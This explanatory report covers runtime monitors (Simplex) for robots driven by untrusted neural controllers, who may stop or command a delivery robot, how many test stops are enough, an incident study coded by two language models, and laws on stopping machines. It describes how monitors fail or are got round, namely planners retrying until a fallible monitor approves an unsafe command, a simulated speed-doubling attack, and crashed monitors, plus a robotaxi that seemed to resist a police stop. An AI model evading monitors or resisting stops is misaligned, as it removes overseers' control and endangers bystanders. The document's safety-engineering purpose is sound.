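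The third step is to check whether the machine can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safe controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states, so designers add a margin for the furthest the machine could move between checks.

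Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a wall at 1.5 m/s and can speed up or brake at 1 m/s². At that speed, it needs 1.13 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the robot could reach 1.6 m/s and cover 0.16 m before the next check, and it would then need 1.28 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to braking when the wall is less than 1.44 m away.

| Design | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
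|---|---|
| As above | 1.44 m |
| A check every 0.5 s | 2.88 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 0.80 m |

Better brakes let the neural network drive closer to obstacles, even though the network itself is no safer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly argues that switching rules depend on how well engineers can describe the states that the fallback can recover from.

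The safe controller also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A ground vehicle can stop, but *Run Time Assurance* suggests a circling pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. It can be difficult to prove in advance that the safe controller will always reach that state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The monitor approves a sequence of commands that ends safely and keeps that sequence in reserve until it has approved a newer one.

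Designers must also decide when the high-performance controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the machine is safe again, which can cause rapid switching between controllers. A latched system waits for a set condition, such as a person's approval. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the machine to be both safe and stable before control is returned.

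### A rover with an untrusted controller

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried this on a small rover driven along a laboratory corridor by a neural network trained in simulation. The network and the safe controller shared one circuit board but ran in separate virtual machines, isolated parts of the same computer. The network's virtual machine had a camera and an internet connection. The safe controller's had neither, and only it could command the motors.

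The monitor measured distances with a lidar, a laser scanner. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. After a stop, a person had to acknowledge what had happened before the network could drive again.

The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within its 0.1 s cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the speed limits took effect near the walls and it finished the course. These few successful demonstrations don't show how often the system would fail.

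The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network's speed commands never exceed 1 m/s. That argument is weak because the design treats the network as untrustworthy, and their own simulated attack removed the 1 m/s limit. The zones should be large enough for the fastest speed the motors can reach, even if the rover then needs a wider corridor.

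### What the monitor cannot cover

A monitor's calculations depend on its model of the machine and its surroundings. On a wet floor, the delivery robot may brake at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1. The monitor would still switch at 1.44 m, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of Simplex as letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. A monitor should therefore check those assumptions, for example by measuring how hard the robot braked last time and increasing the switching distance if it braked weakly.

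Bad sensor data is harder to deal with. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose a robot's lidar shines through glass, so a closed glass door looks much like an open doorway. The monitor should let the robot through the doorway and stop it at the door. The limit is:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

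Here *α* is the chance of approving an unsafe action, such as driving into the glass, and *β* is the chance of blocking a safe one, such as using the doorway. *δ* measures how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

If the readings are identical and the robot must get through nine open doorways in ten, the monitor will approve at least nine glass doors in ten. If *δ* is 0.5, the minimum falls to four in ten. Better software can't lower these minimums, so the engineer has to add a sensor that detects glass, such as ultrasound, or accept a robot that refuses most doorways.

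The same paper identifies a problem with controllers that try again after a rejection. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands. If a planner proposes ten unsafe commands in turn and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40%. After 50 attempts it is 92%. This can happen even if the planner isn't trying to get round the monitor, because many planners routinely generate alternatives. Wan and colleagues' solution is for the monitor to compute a set of safe actions before it receives any proposals, so that the number of attempts makes no difference.

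The guarantee also holds only if the main controller has no other route to the motors and the monitor keeps running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the safe controller. A simple remedy is a hardware timer that triggers a stop if the monitor misses a cycle.

Installing two copies of the same learned component adds little protection, because both can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for this reason. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry uses diverse designs to protect against software faults that affect every identical copy.

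Simplex can't detect whether a machine is doing what people want. A delivery robot that drives carefully to the wrong house stays in recoverable states the whole way. A person has to correct it with a command, and several people may be giving commands at once.

### Who can command a delivery robot

A shop might own a delivery robot that uses the pavement. A remote operator watches it and other robots by camera, anyone nearby can press a stop button on its body, and police officers carry a device that identifies them to it. The table shows one workable way to divide authority among the shop, the operator, bystanders and the police.

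| Person | Stop | Move or redirect | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Always | No | No |
| Police | Always, and can place a hold | Yes, at walking pace | Can lift a hold, after which the operator restarts the robot |
| Remote operator | Always | Yes, unless police have placed a hold | Yes, once the cameras show a clear area |
| Owner | Always | Can change the destination | Only after a repair or inspection |

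The robot should rank commands by type before it ranks the people giving them. A stop takes precedence over any order to move, whoever sends it. If the robot ranked people first, a remote owner could cancel a bystander's stop while somebody's foot was under a wheel. When orders to move conflict, the robot should obey the police first, then the operator, then the owner.

A robot should obey anyone's order to stop but require proof of authority for an order to move, as with hand signals to a robotaxi. Perez notes that railway law already allows fines for misusing an emergency stop. A company can tolerate needless stops. If passers-by stopped each of 200 robots once a day and each restart took an operator two minutes, restarts would take less than seven hours of staff time a day.

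| Conflict | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| A bystander presses stop while the operator is driving | Stops, and ignores the joystick until the operator centres it and orders a restart |
| The operator restarts it and the bystander presses stop again | Stops again |
| The owner sends a new address during a police hold | Stores the address and stays where it is |
| Somebody without a valid police device orders it into a closed street | Refuses, though it would have obeyed an order to stop |
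| The link drops while it is stopped | Stays stopped |
| A bystander has stopped it on a tram track and police want it moved | Lets the officer release the wheels and push it clear |

The tram track is the one exception to the rule that a stop comes first. The officer is beside the robot and can check that nobody is caught in it, which a remote operator may be unable to do. Releasing the wheels also leaves the motors off. The release has to work without a phone call to the company, as with a stuck robotaxi.

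Restarting a robot needs as much care as stopping it, because somebody may have reached into it while it was stopped. If a bystander and a police officer have both stopped the robot, releasing the officer's stop shouldn't cancel the bystander's. The robot should keep every active stop through a reboot and show the operator who or what caused each one.

### Tests that could prove the override wrong

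Before testing, the engineers should write down what counts as success. For this robot, it could be stopping completely within 2 seconds and 1.5 m of the button press, touching nobody, and staying still until an authorised person restarts it. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a slow stop a success afterwards.

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Stops at randomly chosen moments in every mode | Postures or manoeuvres from which the fallback fails |
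| Stops with the radio link cut | A button that depends on a distant server |
| Stops with the heaviest load, on a slope and on a wet surface | Braking worse than the monitor assumes |
| Stops while the robot's computer is busy | Delays that don't appear in a quiet laboratory |
| Stops by people who have never seen the robot | A button that users can't find or are afraid to press |
| A crash of the main controller or the monitor | Motors that keep running without supervision |
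| Releasing the button, rebooting and reconnecting | A robot that starts again by itself |

Testers should press the button at times set by a random number generator. Otherwise they tend to press it when the robot is upright and in the open, and would miss failures like the G1's, which happened while it was picking things up. Load can matter just as much as timing. With a signal delay of 0.2 s, the delivery robot needs about 1.4 m to stop. If a heavy parcel reduces its braking from 1 to 0.75 m/s², it needs 1.8 m and fails the test.

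The test with untrained people should measure time from the first sign of danger, not from the button press. A tester could have the robot drive towards a dummy and ask the volunteer only to watch. If the volunteer looks for the button on the wrong side, the override has failed, even if its electronics work.

### How many successful stops are enough

Suppose the override fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

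(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free trials that an override with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 1%, they need at least 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
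|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

At two minutes a trial, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about ten hours, and ruling out 0.01% takes about a thousand. The engineers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep testing after a failure until the figures look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

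The result applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. If a robot has six modes and the engineers divide 300 trials equally among them, each mode gets 50, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above about 6% in any one mode. To show a failure rate below 1% in every mode, they need 299 trials in each, or 1,794 in total.

Repeating one easy stop on level ground 299 times won't reveal a fault that appears only on a slope. Tests with untrained people are especially hard to run, because each trial needs a new volunteer. Showing with 95% confidence that untrained people fail less than 1% of the time takes 299 volunteers, all of whom must succeed.

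If a stop fails and the engineers fix the cause, they have changed the machine and should restart their count of successful test stops. They should do the same after a software update that could affect stopping. This is a good reason to keep the stop circuit and the safe controller separate from the software that changes every month. Engineers still need to retest after an update, but with this separation a much smaller set of tests can be enough.

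### What was missing in recorded incidents

Perez took his 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, somebody had a way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked the technology or the legal authority to carry it out. He classed none of the incidents as impossible to stop in principle.

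The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in the other 126. Among cases of physical harm, technology was missing more often, in 51 cases compared with 13 for authority. But 18 of those 51 involved chatbots and similar systems that had, for example, contributed to self-harm or given bad medical advice. A better comparison for robots is the set of cases in which systems acted with little supervision and caused physical harm. Technology was missing in 22 of those cases and authority in two.

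"Missing technology" often meant that the machine couldn't detect the danger. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras didn't distinguish the trailer from the bright sky. Another is a security robot that hit a small child in a California shopping mall the same year. A red button probably wouldn't have helped in either case. Both machines needed a monitor with better sensors, and monitoring is also the weakest part of Simplex.

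The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents an accident is less likely to be included. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so he recorded no stop for the mall, although it took its robots off patrol within days. He does count the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, although it involved no switch on the aircraft. Of the 241 stops he found, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

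He found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022. Cruise said that the car had yielded and then moved to the nearest safe place to pull over. If so, what looked like resistance was the car moving to a minimal risk condition, and the count should probably be one.

### What two language models can and cannot code

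Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. Perez wrote the rules, settled many of their disagreements himself and resolved the rest using rules he had fixed in advance.

| Question | How often the models agreed |
|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% |
| What stopped the system, if anything? | 80% |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% |

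The last question is the hardest because it is about something that didn't happen. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, one coder might say a stop was available and another might say it was missing. Perez generally resolved doubtful cases against his own argument, which makes the main findings more believable.

The models could agree and still be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistaken associations. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they agreed and changed the classification in five. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole set may be lower, though nobody knows by how much. He also has no figure for how often the models agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical.

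That split partly reflects a rule that the models had to class harm from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. The rule accounts for many of the 506 legal cases but has little effect on robots. The finding about physical harm rests on only 64 incidents and a comparison that Perez did not plan in advance. The difference is still too large for a few misclassified cases to explain, so it is reasonable evidence that moving machines often lack the means to stop in time. It isn't precise enough for a regulator to estimate how much each kind of sensor or button would help.

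### What the law requires

Rules on stopping machines are scattered across product, traffic and military law.

| Rule | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines have an emergency stop that works in every mode | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |
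| UN Regulation 157 | A driver can take back control from automated lane keeping | In force |
| UN regulation on driverless systems | Cars that need no human driver meet common safety rules | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Companies answer first responders and clear restricted zones | In force since July 2026 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force | Defence Department policy, 2023 version |

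The AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had delayed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

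As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state. It therefore leaves open whether a humanoid standing under its own power has come to a halt. The button is for the company using the system, and no public authority has the power to press it. Authorities can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, but the manufacturer can have up to 15 working days to comply. That may be fast enough for a biased recruitment program, but it is too slow to help someone whose hand is in a machine.

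The Act can also give a company duties that it is unable to carry out. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system normally takes over the original provider's duties. A courier firm that modified a robot in this way could become responsible for its stop function while the original manufacturer still controlled the underlying software.

**The Machinery Regulation** is more practical for robot builders. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it, start it and move it to a safe position, and may do so only when they can see the area directly or by camera. These rules answer some of the questions about the delivery robot that Article 14 leaves open, but they don't rank the authority of an owner, an operator and the police.

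**Vehicle rules** divide authority differently depending on who is in the car. Under Regulation 157, a driver can override automated lane keeping by steering, but the car may reduce or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. A false detection could therefore block a driver who is steering correctly. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so California puts duties on the company instead of giving firefighters a control at the car.

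Directive 3000.09 doesn't require that an operator can always call off an autonomous weapon. It covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, and treats those with a human override as one type among several. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or request the operator's input before continuing. This rule would work for a drone that loses its link, provided the drone can detect that it has reached a limit. The Directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. It is internal policy, so the US Defense Department can revise it without Congress, and it doesn't bind other countries' forces.

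Perez surveyed forty instruments that specifically govern AI and found binding duties to stop something in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this would work, because so many agencies share the power and none has a dedicated organisation for using it.

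His count leaves out vehicle codes and other laws that regulated an activity before AI became part of it. Robots and cars may therefore still have to meet stopping requirements even where AI law has none. A robot in a European factory, for example, already needs an emergency stop under the older machinery rules. Perez proposes a similar rule for equipment controlled by AI, which would need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training.

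None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. For a single machine, the person beside it can check that the area is clear. When a regulator has stopped a fleet of thousands over a software fault, somebody also has to decide whether the fix works. The manufacturer has the best information about the fix, but also the strongest interest in approving it. An independent tester could repeat the stops that failed, along with enough new ones to support the claimed failure rate, before the fleet moves again.
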